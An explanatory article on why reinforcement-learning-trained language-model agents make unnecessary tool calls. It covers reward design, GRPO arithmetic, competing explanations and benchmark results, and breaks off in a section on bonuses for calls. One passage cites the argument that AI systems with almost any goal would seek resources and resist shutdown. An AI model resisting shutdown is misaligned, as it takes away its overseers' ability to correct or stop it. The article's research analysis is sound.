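# Unnecessary tool calls and information gathering in agents trained by reinforcement learning

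## Tool calls, training by reward and what counts as an excess call

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece, or token, at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software that acts on what it writes, so that its output can start a web search, run code or open a file. Many agents learn to use these tools partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training program makes whatever it did in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

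Agents trained by reinforcement learning often gather information that the task does not require. They search for facts the model can recall from memory, or open files irrelevant to the request. Researchers call this tool overuse, or over-search when the tool is a search engine, and they disagree about the cause. Reinforcement learning may have made agents gather information out of habit, whether or not they need it. There are also more mundane explanations. Training may not penalize calls, the model may misjudge what it knows, or it may judge correctly but fail to act on that judgement.

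### How a tool call runs

A tool call is a model's written request for an operation, such as a search, which software then carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the arrangement as a contract. The developer specifies which operations are available and what form their inputs take, and the model writes its requests in that form. The result of each call is added to the conversation. The model's context is all the text it has to work from at a given moment, including the results so far.

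*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version of this loop. The prompt instructs the model to reason first, allows it to search if it lacks some knowledge, and adds that it can search "as many times as you want". To search, the model writes a query between two special markers. A program halts the model at the closing marker, sends the query to a search engine and pastes the results into the text between another pair of markers. The model can then reason further, search again, or write an answer between a third pair of markers, which ends the attempt. If it writes neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a sentence telling it to rethink. A cap on the number of actions stops attempts that never reach an answer. One complete attempt, from prompt to final answer and including every search, is called a rollout.

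In many models, a tool call begins when the model generates a special token instead of an ordinary word. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's tendency to call a tool by comparing the probability of this token with that of the most probable alternative. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model makes a call whenever the tool token has the higher probability. No separate component checks whether the call is worthwhile, so any restraint must come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

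### Training on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs a score, which a program can compute for some tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists the usual ways to do this: matching the answer against a reference, running the code against tests, or checking that the output follows a formatting rule. Each gives a score of 1 or 0.

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded an early version, R1-Zero, for correct and properly formatted final answers, and put no constraint on its reasoning. Its success rate on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, with more checking and more attempts at alternative solutions, although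 neither length nor checking was rewarded. DeepSeek-R1 could not use tools, so this is not evidence about tool calls, but it does show that rewarding outcomes can encourage behaviour that uses more computation, much of it useful. Guo and colleagues also report that the finished model still overthinks simple questions.

Jin and colleagues applied the same method to search. Their model earns 1 if its extracted answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. This reward is outcome-only, so it does not depend on how many searches the model makes or whether they are relevant. The training update uses only the tokens the model wrote, including its queries, and skips the pasted search results.

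To turn rewards into updates, both teams used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO (Jin and colleagues tried an older method as well). The training program samples a group of rollouts for the same question and scores each one. It then computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator so that it is never zero. Training makes the tokens in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A further term penalises drift from a reference model.

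In an example from Hugging Face's course material, four of eight rollouts on one question are right. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.53, so each right answer gets +0.94 and each wrong one −0.94. (The course uses the sample standard deviation; the population version gives exactly ±1.) Mroueh derives the general rule for right-or-wrong rewards. If a share *p* of the rollouts succeeds, a right answer gets √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and a wrong one gets −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With seven of eight right, each success gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, because questions that nearly all rollouts get right or nearly all get wrong produce larger advantages.

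If all eight rollouts in the example answer correctly, four after five searches each and four without searching, every reward equals the mean. Every advantage is then zero, and this question doesn't push the model towards searching or away from it. If one rollout fails instead, the seven successes each get an advantage of +0.38. GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a rollout, so it reinforces a pointless query in a successful rollout exactly as much as the reasoning that produced the answer.

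### What makes a call excess

Qian and colleagues gave an early definition in 2025, when they proposed SMART, a method for reducing overuse. They say a model overuses a tool when it calls the tool even though its own knowledge would have been enough. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) widens the definition to any call that yields no new information, and divides such calls into two kinds. A call is redundant if the model could have answered alone, as when it sends 21 + 59 to a calculator. A call is irrelevant if the tool cannot help at all, as when the user asks about a poem and the only tool available is a currency converter. Zeng and colleagues think that models make irrelevant calls to cover gaps in their reasoning, but this is an interpretation, because they observe only the calls.

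Neither category depends on the cost of a call, but a definition of an excess call has to include it. A search that raises the chance of a right answer from 98% to 98.01% adds something, but hardly anyone would think it worthwhile. Zeng and colleagues therefore consider a call justified only if its gain in the chance of success exceeds its cost relative to the reward. An excess call is one that fails this test, and redundant and irrelevant calls are the clearest examples.

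The opposite error is under-use, where the model answers without a tool although it cannot reliably get the answer right on its own. *When Does Correction Become Repair* (2026) uses "over-delegation" for needless calls and "tool bypass" for missing ones. Any remedy that merely makes a model call tools less often can reduce over-delegation but increase tool bypass.

An unnecessary tool call costs money for the search or computing time and makes the user wait. Its result also stays in the context, so the model works with a longer and more cluttered text for the rest of the rollout. Zeng and colleagues found that most of the models they tested did worse on easy mathematics questions with a code tool than without one, and they attribute this to the extra context. A call can also expose data, because a query contains whatever the model put into it. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes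 tools that run inside the developer's own application from tools such as web search that run on Anthropic's servers. If an agent summarising a confidential contract searches the web for a name it found there, it sends that name outside the developer's application, even though the summary didn't need the search.

Final-answer accuracy does not reveal excess calls. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with the question of whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers. One agent looks up each man in turn, another answers from memory, and both say yes. A benchmark that reports only accuracy gives both agents the same score, and so does an outcome-only reward. Average accuracy can also hide a loss on easy questions if tools help a great deal on hard ones. To find excess calls, an evaluator has to count the calls and also test the same model on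 the same questions without tools.

That second measurement establishes whether a tool is necessary, and much of the earlier research skipped it. Cheng and colleagues point out that previous studies, including SMART, gave each question one fixed label for all models, assigned by human annotators or a strong model acting as judge. This works well enough at the extremes, since every model needs a tool to find today's weather and none needs one to paraphrase a paragraph. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses a finer scale, but its ratings are still shared across models. It counts tasks as easy if most models can reliably solve them without tools and hard if most cannot.

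Cheng and colleagues label whether each question requires a tool, separately for each model. They run the model ten times without tools, at a setting that lets its answers vary, and label the tool unnecessary only if all ten answers are correct.

Take 867 × 671, one of their sample problems (the answer is 581,757). Suppose that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, gets it right ten times out of ten, and that Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from Meta, slips on a digit twice. A calculator call is then excess for Qwen and necessary for Llama, although the question and the calculator are the same. The two outcomes are invented, but the pattern is common. Of the 4,000 arithmetic problems in the study, 578 were tool-necessary for Qwen3-8B and 2,085 for Llama-3.2-3B. Whatever the overlap, at least 1,507 problems required a calculator for the Llama model and not for the Qwen model. A single label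 per question would have misjudged one of the two every time. (Cheng and colleagues tested released models and trained none of their own, so these labels cannot tie anything to reinforcement learning. They only establish who needed the tool.)

The ten-run rule is strict and somewhat arbitrary. When Cheng and colleagues varied the number of runs, the share of arithmetic problems labeled tool-necessary, averaged over their four models, rose from 26.2% with five runs to 34.7% with fifteen, because each extra run gives a model another chance to fail. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time will get all ten runs right only about 60% of the time, so the label is partly luck for questions near the boundary.

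Zeng and colleagues use a very different threshold. In their main comparison, a question is simple for a model if it answers correctly in at least half of eight tool-free runs, and they treat tool calls on simple questions as unnecessary. If a model gets a question right three times in four without tools, they would count a call as overuse, while the ten-run rule would almost certainly count it as necessary. The ten-run rule seems closer to the truth here, since a tool that raises accuracy from 75% to near certainty is probably worth a few seconds. Some of the calls in Zeng and colleagues' overuse figures would therefore count as worthwhile under their own cost test.

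### Whether a double-check is excess

Sometimes a model has the right answer and looks it up anyway. Researchers disagree on whether that is waste.

Wang and colleagues set a strict standard, under which an agent should call an external tool only if it cannot resolve the remaining uncertainty by reasoning over what it already has. They define a model's knowledge boundary as the edge of the set of tasks it can complete reliably unaided. The model cannot observe this boundary, so it has to estimate its chance of solving the task alone. It should reason if the estimate is at or above some threshold and call a tool if it is below. The estimate changes during a rollout because each result adds to the context, and a good first search can make the next one unnecessary.

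Part of their case is that tool calls add delay and dependence on outside systems. Their more distinctive argument is that an agent that keeps delegating tasks it could do itself gets no practice at them and does not improve. They argue this from their framework, and it seems plausible for a model still in training. It is much less convincing for a deployed model with fixed weights, which learns nothing lasting from a question whether it searches or not.

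One reason for a model to check its answers with tools is that its memory is unreliable. Its stored knowledge stops at the end of its training, and some of that knowledge is wrong. A model can also be consistently wrong. Cheng and colleagues can tell a reliable model from a consistently wrong one because they have the reference answers, but nobody has a reference answer to a question that a user has just typed in. Checking can also let the user verify the answer. When Claude, Anthropic's model, searches the web, its response cites the results, so a reader who doubts the answer can open the source.

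*Before Agents Decide* (2026) makes the argument more generally, using a Rubik's cube. Turning the whole cube in one's hands reveals a hidden face and makes the next move easier to judge, though it brings the cube no closer to being solved. The psychologists Kirsh and Maglio called such moves epistemic actions in 1994. An agent that sees only one face cannot work out the others by reasoning alone, and the paper proposes that agents judge whether they have enough evidence before they answer or act. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) applies a similar standard to actions with consequences. Before refunding a charge as a duplicate, for example, an agent should establish that this particular charge is a duplicate, that it is still eligible for a refund and that the amount is right. If the agent looked up a different charge with the same values, the refund may go through and even be correct, but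 the agent's evidence did not support it.

These positions lead to different verdicts on the same event, an agent that looks up something it would have got right anyway:

| Measure | What decides the matter | Verdict on the double-check |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, following SMART | Whether the model's own knowledge sufficed | Redundant, so overuse |
| Cheng and colleagues | Ten tool-free runs by the same model | Unnecessary after ten correct runs; necessary after nine |
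| *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* | Whether most models can do the task unaided | Unnecessary on easy tasks, whatever this model can do |
| Wang and colleagues | Estimated chance of success against a threshold | Unjustified at or above the threshold, justified below it |
| *From Evidence to Action* | Evidence established before a consequential action | Required if the action depends on it |
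| Outcome-only reward | Correctness of the final answer | No difference, unless the check changes the answer |

Measures of excess tool calls are based on the agent's logged behaviour, and in a log a deliberate check looks the same as a call made out of habit. Some of the calls they count as excess must therefore be deliberate checks.

The disagreement is narrow. Wang and colleagues would have to agree with the checkers about the refund, because the model can't get the current status of a charge from its weights or by reasoning. They also allow the threshold to vary with risk tolerance, so a cautious operator can set it at 99% and justify many checks within their framework. The two sides still disagree about settled facts that the model knows well, such as Verdi's profession. Searching for such a fact will almost never change the answer, but it does provide a source. If the user asked for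 a source, the call is necessary even on the strict view, because the model cannot reliably supply one from memory. If the user only wanted a yes or a no, there seems to be little reason to search.

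## Four explanations and what each predicts

Zeng and colleagues write their cost test for tool calls as an inequality, and researchers disagree about which part of it goes wrong when agents overuse tools.

### The call condition

Zeng and colleagues treat the decision as a choice between two actions, answering from memory or calling a tool first. They give each action a value:

utility = R × (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) − λ × cost

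R is the reward for a correct answer. The cost can be money, time or simply the number of calls, and λ (lambda) is the weight it carries. Nobody knows in advance whether an answer will be right, so the comparison uses averages. A call is worth R × P(tool) − λ × cost(tool), where P(tool) is the chance of a correct answer after the call. Answering directly is worth R × P(memory) − λ × cost(memory). Calling is better when

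P(tool) − P(memory) > (λ / R) × (cost(tool) − cost(memory))

The left side of this call condition is the gain in the chance of success, and the right side is the extra reward the agent gives up.

Suppose that a correct answer scores 1 and each call subtracts 0.05, the figure given in one of the prompts in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026). On an easy question, searching raises the model's chance of being right from 0.97 to 0.98. That gain of 0.01 is smaller than the deduction, so the model should answer from memory. On a hard question, searching raises the chance from 0.30 to 0.60. That gain of 0.30 is six times the deduction, so the model should search.

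The threshold depends on how training scores wrong answers. When Zeng and colleagues trained models with a penalty for tool calls, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one earned −1, and the program subtracted 0.05 per call only from correct answers. Under that rule, a single call raises the expected reward if it multiplies the chance of success by more than about 1.026. To justify the call, the chance of success with the tool would have to exceed 0.995 on the easy question and only 0.308 on the hard one, so the conclusions for both questions stay the same. But an agent that makes sixteen calls and still gets the answer wrong receives no penalty for the calls.

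The condition covers one decision, but a rollout contains many, and a first search may only find the name that a second search needs. P(tool) therefore has to mean the chance of success if the agent makes this call and then continues sensibly. This makes it harder to say when an agent should give up on a failing search engine, because one useless result is weak evidence that the next will be useless too.

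### Free calls

An outcome-only reward sets λ to zero. The right side of the inequality becomes 0, so the search on the easy question is now optimal, because 0.01 is greater than 0. The user still loses 0.05 from the search, so the call is excessive under the user's λ. Zeng and colleagues call this rational overuse. In their training runs with an outcome-only reward, the number of calls rose during training.

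This argument covers only cases where the tool improves accuracy. If the tool adds nothing, both sides are zero and the reward favours neither action. If the tool lowers accuracy, an outcome-only reward favours answering directly. So free calls cannot justify the tool use that made most of Zeng and colleagues' models worse at easy mathematics. An ideal reasoner could never expect to do worse by looking at free information, since it could disregard it, but language models evidently can do worse.

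Training also creates more pressure to search on hard questions than on easy ones. Suppose a GRPO group has eight rollouts on the easy question, four that search and four that don't. In about 82% of such groups, all eight are correct and the model learns nothing from the question. On the hard question, more than 99% of such groups contain both successes and failures, and the searching rollouts succeed twice as often. So nearly all the pressure to search comes from questions where searching is worthwhile. If the model also searches on easy questions, the most likely reason is that a tendency it learned on hard questions has spread.

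### Misjudged knowledge or tools

If a model weighs the benefit of a tool call against its penalty, it must use estimates of its chances of answering correctly. Zeng and colleagues describe two ways these estimates can go wrong. The model may underrate its own memory, and it may trust the tool almost completely. Suppose that on the easy question it estimates its chance at 0.70 without a search, when the true chance is 0.97, and at 1.00 with one. It then expects a gain of 0.30 and searches, even with a penalty of 0.05 per call. A penalty large enough to prevent this search would also prevent the worthwhile search on the hard question.

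The opposite mistake produces under-use. A model that estimates its chance of answering the hard question correctly without searching at 0.95, when it is really 0.30, is unlikely to search. Misjudgement therefore predicts over-use on some questions and under-use on others.

This explanation is difficult to prove from behaviour alone. Zeng and colleagues infer it mainly from models calling tools no less often on questions they could reliably answer unaided, but a model that called out of habit would produce the same pattern. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) comes closer by separately measuring how much help a model thinks it needs, using prompts that leave out the tool. This perceived need did not consistently predict whether the model called. The study then treats the call itself as a sign that the model expected the tool to help. This assumes that actions follow from judgements, which is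 the point in dispute.

### Judgements that never reach action

A model could have accurate information about whether it needs a tool and call it anyway. In terms of the inequality, its estimates would be right, but comparing them would not affect whether it outputs the token that starts a call.

Researchers look for this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether a question requires a tool. Cheng and colleagues applied one to released models and found that in most cases where a model made a needless call or skipped a needed one, the probe's prediction was correct. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* describes a similar result in six released models, whose activations contained this information before the models began writing their answers. Neither study trained models with and without reinforcement learning, so neither shows whether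 reinforcement learning causes the mismatch between the models' activations and their actions.

However, a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model has reached a judgement. In arithmetic, the length of an expression strongly predicts whether a model will make a mistake, so a classifier could succeed by detecting length alone. Cheng and colleagues' probes did worse on factual questions, where the wording gives few clues to difficulty.

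Asking the model avoids some of this trouble. Zhang and colleagues replaced search results with irrelevant paragraphs and asked agents to rate each one. The agents nearly always rated them useless, but most kept searching. Most of the agents were general chat models, so this finding isn't specific to reinforcement learning either.

### Calling out of habit

In everyday speech, a habit is anything a person does often. Psychologists who study learning use the word more narrowly, and they have a test for whether a behavior is a habit.

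A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press it because it expects food, or because seeing the lever triggers the pressing. *Model-Based Decision Making and Model-Free Learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2020) traces these accounts to the psychologists Edward Tolman and Edward Thorndike, respectively. Tolman's account predicts that the rat will stop if it no longer wants the food or if pressing no longer produces food, while Thorndike's predicts that it will carry on in both cases.

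Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, turned the first of these into an experiment. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then put them off the pellets by pairing the pellets with a drug that made the rats ill. In this kind of test, called outcome devaluation, the rats then get the lever back but no pellets, so they can't learn anything new from pressing. The action was goal-directed if they press less and habitual if they press as before.

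Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed the lever less. López, Soto and Bura (2016) recount that later work with longer training suggested a shift to habit, and that other researchers have disputed that conclusion. Results in people are weaker still. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit and colleagues describe five failed attempts to produce habits in volunteers through extensive practice.

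#### Stored and fresh evaluation

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, suggest why long training might matter. An animal can work out each time that pressing a lever will drop food into a tray, where it can eat it. Or it can store a single number that summarises how much reward has followed pressing in the past. The stored number is quick to use but doesn't record what the reward was. If the food turns bad, a fresh calculation immediately gives pressing a value of zero, while the stored number doesn't change until the animal presses again and gets the bad food.

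In their theory, the brain relies on whichever method is more certain, which favours fresh evaluation early in training and stored values later. Some well-practised actions should still depend on fresh evaluation, though. Rats that had learned two actions for two different foods still responded to devaluation after extensive training. If the same holds for software agents, one that trains with a single search tool on one kind of question is more likely to form a habit than one that chooses among several tools.

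Stored values are only one theory of habits. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) gives the classic definition of a habit as a learned link between a stimulus and a response, with no value attached. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) found that participants' habits grew with how often they had made a choice and had little to do with measures based on value.

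GRPO resembles the stimulus-response account more than the others because it stores no value for any action. But repetition alone should have little effect under GRPO, since a rollout with an average score doesn't change the model, however many calls it contains.

#### Testing an agent

The rat experiment doesn't transfer directly to deployed models. A deployed model has fixed weights, so if its operator silently stops valuing searches, it will keep searching whether or not searching is a habit. A fair test has to give the agent some way to find out that searches are no longer valued.

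*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes an experiment for studying compulsive behaviour. Nobody has yet run it. Researchers would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, then make the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it no longer has value. They would then observe, without giving feedback, whether each copy keeps acting to get the outcome. If habit causes the persistence, only the long-trained copy should persist, it should still know which action produces which outcome, and disabling the pathway from cue to response should make it sensitive to the outcome's value again. If poor knowledge of outcomes is the cause, the length of training should make little difference and disabling the pathway shouldn't help. Applied to tool use,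 the experiment would distinguish agents that call a tool out of habit from agents that misjudge the tool.

They also suggest a control they call a told copy, which is the same model without the training, given a description of the training. If the told copy behaves the same way, the trained model may be acting out something it has read, and the reward training may not have caused the behaviour. For example, a model that has read many accounts of diligent researchers might look everything up without any reinforcement learning.

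Tool use also allows simpler tests. The result of a search has no value when the agent already has the information, and a search no longer produces useful results when the search engine is broken. The agent can detect both conditions, the second as soon as it reads the results.

#### Two forms of habit

A context-free habit is a learned tendency to call tools at a rate that doesn't depend on whether the call is useful. Psychologists would probably still look for a stimulus, which might be the presence of a tool. A cue-bound habit is a learned tendency to call tools when the prompt has some surface feature.

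In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a tool call as cue-bound when a cue makes the model much more likely to choose the tool and the tool gives no advantage on the underlying question. They test for this by asking the same question with and without the cue and comparing the call rates. They trained the agents with GRPO and controlled which questions carried the cue, so they can attribute the calls it triggers to the training.

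### Information as a generally useful means

A habit of gathering information might spread more easily than most habits. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would seek resources and resist shutdown. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to knowledge, which helps an agent choose well whatever its goal. He allowed that an agent might prefer to know less if acquiring the knowledge took a lot of time or resources.

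That argument concerns agents that reason well about means and ends. Such an agent would obey the call condition and stop gathering information once nothing it could learn would justify another call, so the argument does not predict excess calls. It does suggest why a tendency learned on one kind of task could generalise. Tasks that involve searching, running code or opening files all reward an agent for looking before it answers, and a model may learn one broad tendency more easily than a separate rule for each.

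In the example above, training barely penalizes such a tendency. With equal numbers of the easy and hard questions and no penalty for calls, an agent that never searches scores 0.635 on average, one that searches only on hard questions scores 0.785, and one that always searches scores 0.79, so searching indiscriminately does best. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, the selective agent leads the one that always searches by 0.76 to 0.74. That lead of 0.02 is about a fifth of the 0.105 by which always searching still beats never searching. Even with a sensible penalty, training rewards calling much more strongly than knowing when to call.

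### Predictions

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of calls, though the patterns often coincide. In the table, the irrelevant cue is a feature, such as a formatting tag, that is unrelated to whether the question needs a tool. The penalty is the amount subtracted from the training reward for each call.

| Explanation | Easy and hard questions | Broken tool | Per-call price in training | Irrelevant cue |
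|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free calls | Calls wherever the tool helps, however slightly | May search up to a known limit, then answers | Least useful calls disappear first | No effect |
| Misjudged knowledge or tool | Needless calls where the model underrates itself, missing calls where it overrates itself | Stops once it recognises that the results are useless | Calls with a small estimated gain disappear, including some useful ones | No effect unless it changes the estimate |
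| Judgement that never reaches action | Calls follow need poorly, though the model has the information | Recognises that the results are useless and searches on | Calls fall with little regard to need | No effect |
| Context-free habit | Same rate on both | Searches on | Calls fall on both | No effect |
| Cue-bound habit | Rate follows the cue, whatever the difficulty | Searches on while the cue is present | Cued calls survive if the cue usually accompanies real need | More calls on the same question |

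Several of these explanations can be true of the same agent, because the lack of a penalty for tool calls is a feature of training, while the others describe what happens inside the trained model. A reward based only on outcomes does not train the model to distinguish useful calls from useless ones, so it can easily make tool calls habitual. It also leaves an exaggerated trust in tools uncorrected.

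The habit explanation overlaps most with the explanation that a model's judgements fail to affect its actions. Both fit a model that knows a search is pointless and searches out of habit. Only the second can explain missing calls, because a weak connection between judgement and action can cause errors in either direction, while a habit of calling tools produces only extra calls. Cheng and colleagues found both errors, in proportions that varied by model and type of question, which is a problem for habit as a general explanation.

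Giving an agent a broken tool only partly separates the explanations. All of them except misjudgement allow long runs of useless searches, so an experimenter also has to find out how the agent interprets the results. The case is clearer when an agent knows its step limit and runs out of steps without answering, because even if calls carry no penalty, it has no reason to give up the chance of a correct answer.

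Adding a penalty for tool calls to the training reward is a more ambiguous test. If calls fall after further training with the penalty, the old reward may have made them worthwhile, or the new training may have weakened a habit. Stating a penalty in the prompt, with no further training, is closer to the devaluation test. An agent that weighs penalties against benefits can respond immediately, while a habitual one should keep making the calls. But an agent might also ignore the stated penalty because its judgements don't control its actions, so persistence alone would not prove a habit.

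## How call counts change when only the final answer is rewarded

GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so the model learns from a question only if some rollouts get it right and others get it wrong. An outcome-only reward can therefore raise or lower the number of tool calls only through these questions. In training runs, the number of calls has sometimes multiplied and sometimes fallen almost to zero.

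### One update by hand

Suppose eight rollouts attempt a hard question, four with a tool and four without. Three with the tool reach the right answer, and one without it does. Half the group is correct, so normalizing by the population standard deviation gives each correct rollout an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The rollouts that called the tool average (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = +0.5, and the others average −0.5. The update therefore makes the token that starts a call more likely, even though the one wrong rollout with the tool pushes that token's probability down.

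When all eight rollouts answer a question correctly, every advantage is 0, so training neither rewards nor penalizes extra calls. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model could still keep the call rate near its starting value, but Zeng and colleagues set that penalty to zero. They also used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards any group in which all the rollouts succeed or all fail. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a training set for a weak model and removed every question that the model always or never answered correctly, because such questions provide no learning signal.

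Calls on easy questions can rise only through drift or through what the model learns on other questions. That learning can spread because the same weights handle every question. An update that makes a call more likely on a competition problem will also make it more likely on a simple sum, unless the model already represents the two differently and the update happens to use that difference.

Drift is the change in call counts that happens by chance. When a question has both successful and failed rollouts, the update reinforces a useless call in the successful ones and suppresses it in the failed ones. Over many groups of rollouts these effects cancel, because useless calls are no more common among successes than among failures. Over a limited number of groups they cancel only roughly, and the reward does not correct the difference.

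On an easier question, seven of eight rollouts might succeed. If the one failure made no call, the rollouts with a call average +0.38 and the others −0.38, which pushes the model toward calling nearly as strongly as on the hard question. If the failure did make a call, the push away from calling is equally strong. A single failure can therefore change the call rate noticeably, but over many groups these pushes have no consistent direction unless the tool changes accuracy.

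### Code calls in mathematics training

Zeng and colleagues tracked call counts while training three models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each model had a Python interpreter and could make up to 16 calls per problem. They used the training method from ReTool, an earlier project that trained models to run code while solving mathematics problems. The model first learns to imitate worked examples through supervised fine-tuning, then goes through reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers.

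During reinforcement learning, the 7B model went from 2.2 to 6.8 tool calls per problem on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Calls rose fastest in the 3B model. Each curve follows one model through training, so this is much better evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning than a comparison between finished models from different developers.

It is less clear that the added calls were excessive. Zeng and colleagues estimated an upper limit on sensible use from each model after supervised fine-tuning. They found the most calls the model made in any correct attempt at each problem, then averaged these maximums over problems. After reinforcement learning, the models consistently exceeded this limit. But a model that has learned to solve harder problems may need more calls than it used in its earlier correct attempts. The limit also comes only from correct attempts, while the trained models' call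 counts are averaged over all attempts, including failures, and a model that can't find the answer has a reason to keep trying. Most of the 7B model's attempts at AIME problems still failed after training.

Their results on separate benchmarks are more informative because one of them, GSM8K, consists of easy grade-school word problems. Each cell below gives accuracy with the tool available, followed by the average number of calls per problem.

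| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain | 60.7%, 1.5 calls | 10.4%, 1.4 calls | 2.9%, 1.5 calls |
| Qwen2.5-7B, outcome-only training | 92.3%, 2.2 calls | 40.0%, 4.5 calls | 23.3%, 8.6 calls |
| Qwen2.5-32B, plain | 91.4%, 1.0 calls | 23.3%, 1.4 calls | 15.0%, 1.4 calls |
| Qwen2.5-32B, outcome-only training | 94.1%, 0.5 calls | 56.9%, 3.2 calls | 54.7%, 4.1 calls |

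In the 32B model, tool calls halved on the easy problems and more than doubled on the hard ones, where accuracy also rose steeply. This is roughly what a user would want, and it shows that a model can learn to call tools more on hard problems without also calling them more on easy ones, even when training does not penalize calls.

After training, the 7B model calls the interpreter more often on all three benchmarks. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose by more than thirty points, but most of that gain seems to be accuracy the model had lost when it was given the tool. Going by Zeng and colleagues' separate results for easy and hard questions, the plain 7B model solves about 91.6% of GSM8K without the tool. The trained model scores less than a point higher while making 2.2 calls per problem, so most of those calls are probably unnecessary. When Zeng and colleagues later trained the model with a penalty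 for each call, nearly all the calls disappeared and accuracy held.

These comparisons are rough. The plain rows seem to show the models before either stage of training, so the differences include any effect of supervised fine-tuning. The 7B model's curve begins at 2.2 calls on AIME problems, while the plain model makes 1.4 or 1.5, so supervised fine-tuning may account for some of the rise. Zeng and colleagues' two tables also give inconsistent results for the plain 7B model with the tool. One implies that it solves about 87.5% of GSM8K and the other gives 60.7%, so the prompts or settings probably differed.

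In the same table, however, ReTool-32B makes 2.5 calls per GSM8K problem and solves 87.3% of the problems, while Zeng and colleagues' own 32B model makes 0.5 calls and solves 94.1%. The two models are the same size, and Zeng and colleagues followed ReTool's training recipe, yet their call rates on these easy problems differ fivefold. One would expect such a gap if training hardly constrains calls on easy problems and leaves the rate to spillover and chance, although small differences in set-up could also explain it.

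### The figure of 65%

Zeng and colleagues also state that models trained by reinforcement learning call tools 65% more. In their introduction, they describe this as an increase that models eventually reach during training, but the figure comes from comparing finished models. On GSM8K problems that each model finds easy, four models trained to use tools by reinforcement learning average 1.42 calls, compared with 0.86 for six open general models.

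The whole difference between the trained models and the open models comes from ReTool-32B, which makes 3.09 calls per easy problem. The other three trained models average 0.87, nearly the same as the open models, and one of the three, ZeroTIR-7B, makes only 0.21, fewer than any of the six open models. The open models also vary in size and family, and their developers may have used reinforcement learning too.

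A fairer test compares each trained model with the one it started from. ReTool starts from Qwen2.5, and on this measure calls rise from 1.03 to 1.19 for the 7B version and from 1.47 to 3.09 for the 32B version. These pairs suggest that training can raise calls on easy problems, but they give no general rate, and calls fell in Zeng and colleagues' own 32B run.

### Searching without behavioural rewards

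*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's report, describes something similar in a small model, with 4 billion parameters, trained to answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The full reward combined correctness with a bonus for grounding the answer in the retrieved text and penalties for the number of calls, repeated searches and malformed requests. When Verma rewarded only correctness, the agent issued far more queries than the questions needed, many of them nearly identical, and its accuracy did not improve.

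Verma argues that extra searches occasionally help and rarely hurt, so their number drifts upwards unless something discourages them. This agrees with the argument that unpenalised calls are worth making whenever they help at all. His evidence is limited, though. He gives no call counts for the finding, and he stopped the correctness-only run at around step 600, after training had collapsed, so the spamming may be a symptom of a failing run rather than how a healthy run would behave. He also tried removing only the cost penalty, which would have been a cleaner test, but he paused that run at around step 250 and draws no firm conclusion from it.

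Verma's correctness score also differed from the all-or-nothing reward in the worked example. It was an F1 score, which measures how many words the answer shares with the reference and can take values between 0 and 1. In standard GRPO, a graded score like this can produce a training signal even on questions the model always gets right. If seven answers score 1 and an eighth scores 0.8 because it includes an extra word, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0, because GRPO divides by the spread of scores within the group. Differences in wording can therefore push the call rate up or down on these questions. It is unclear whether this contributed to the spamming in his run.

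### Paying for calls

Developers sometimes worry instead that a model will use its tools too little, so they add a bonus for calling them. Yu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus 0.1 for each call, with a cap meant to prevent abuse.

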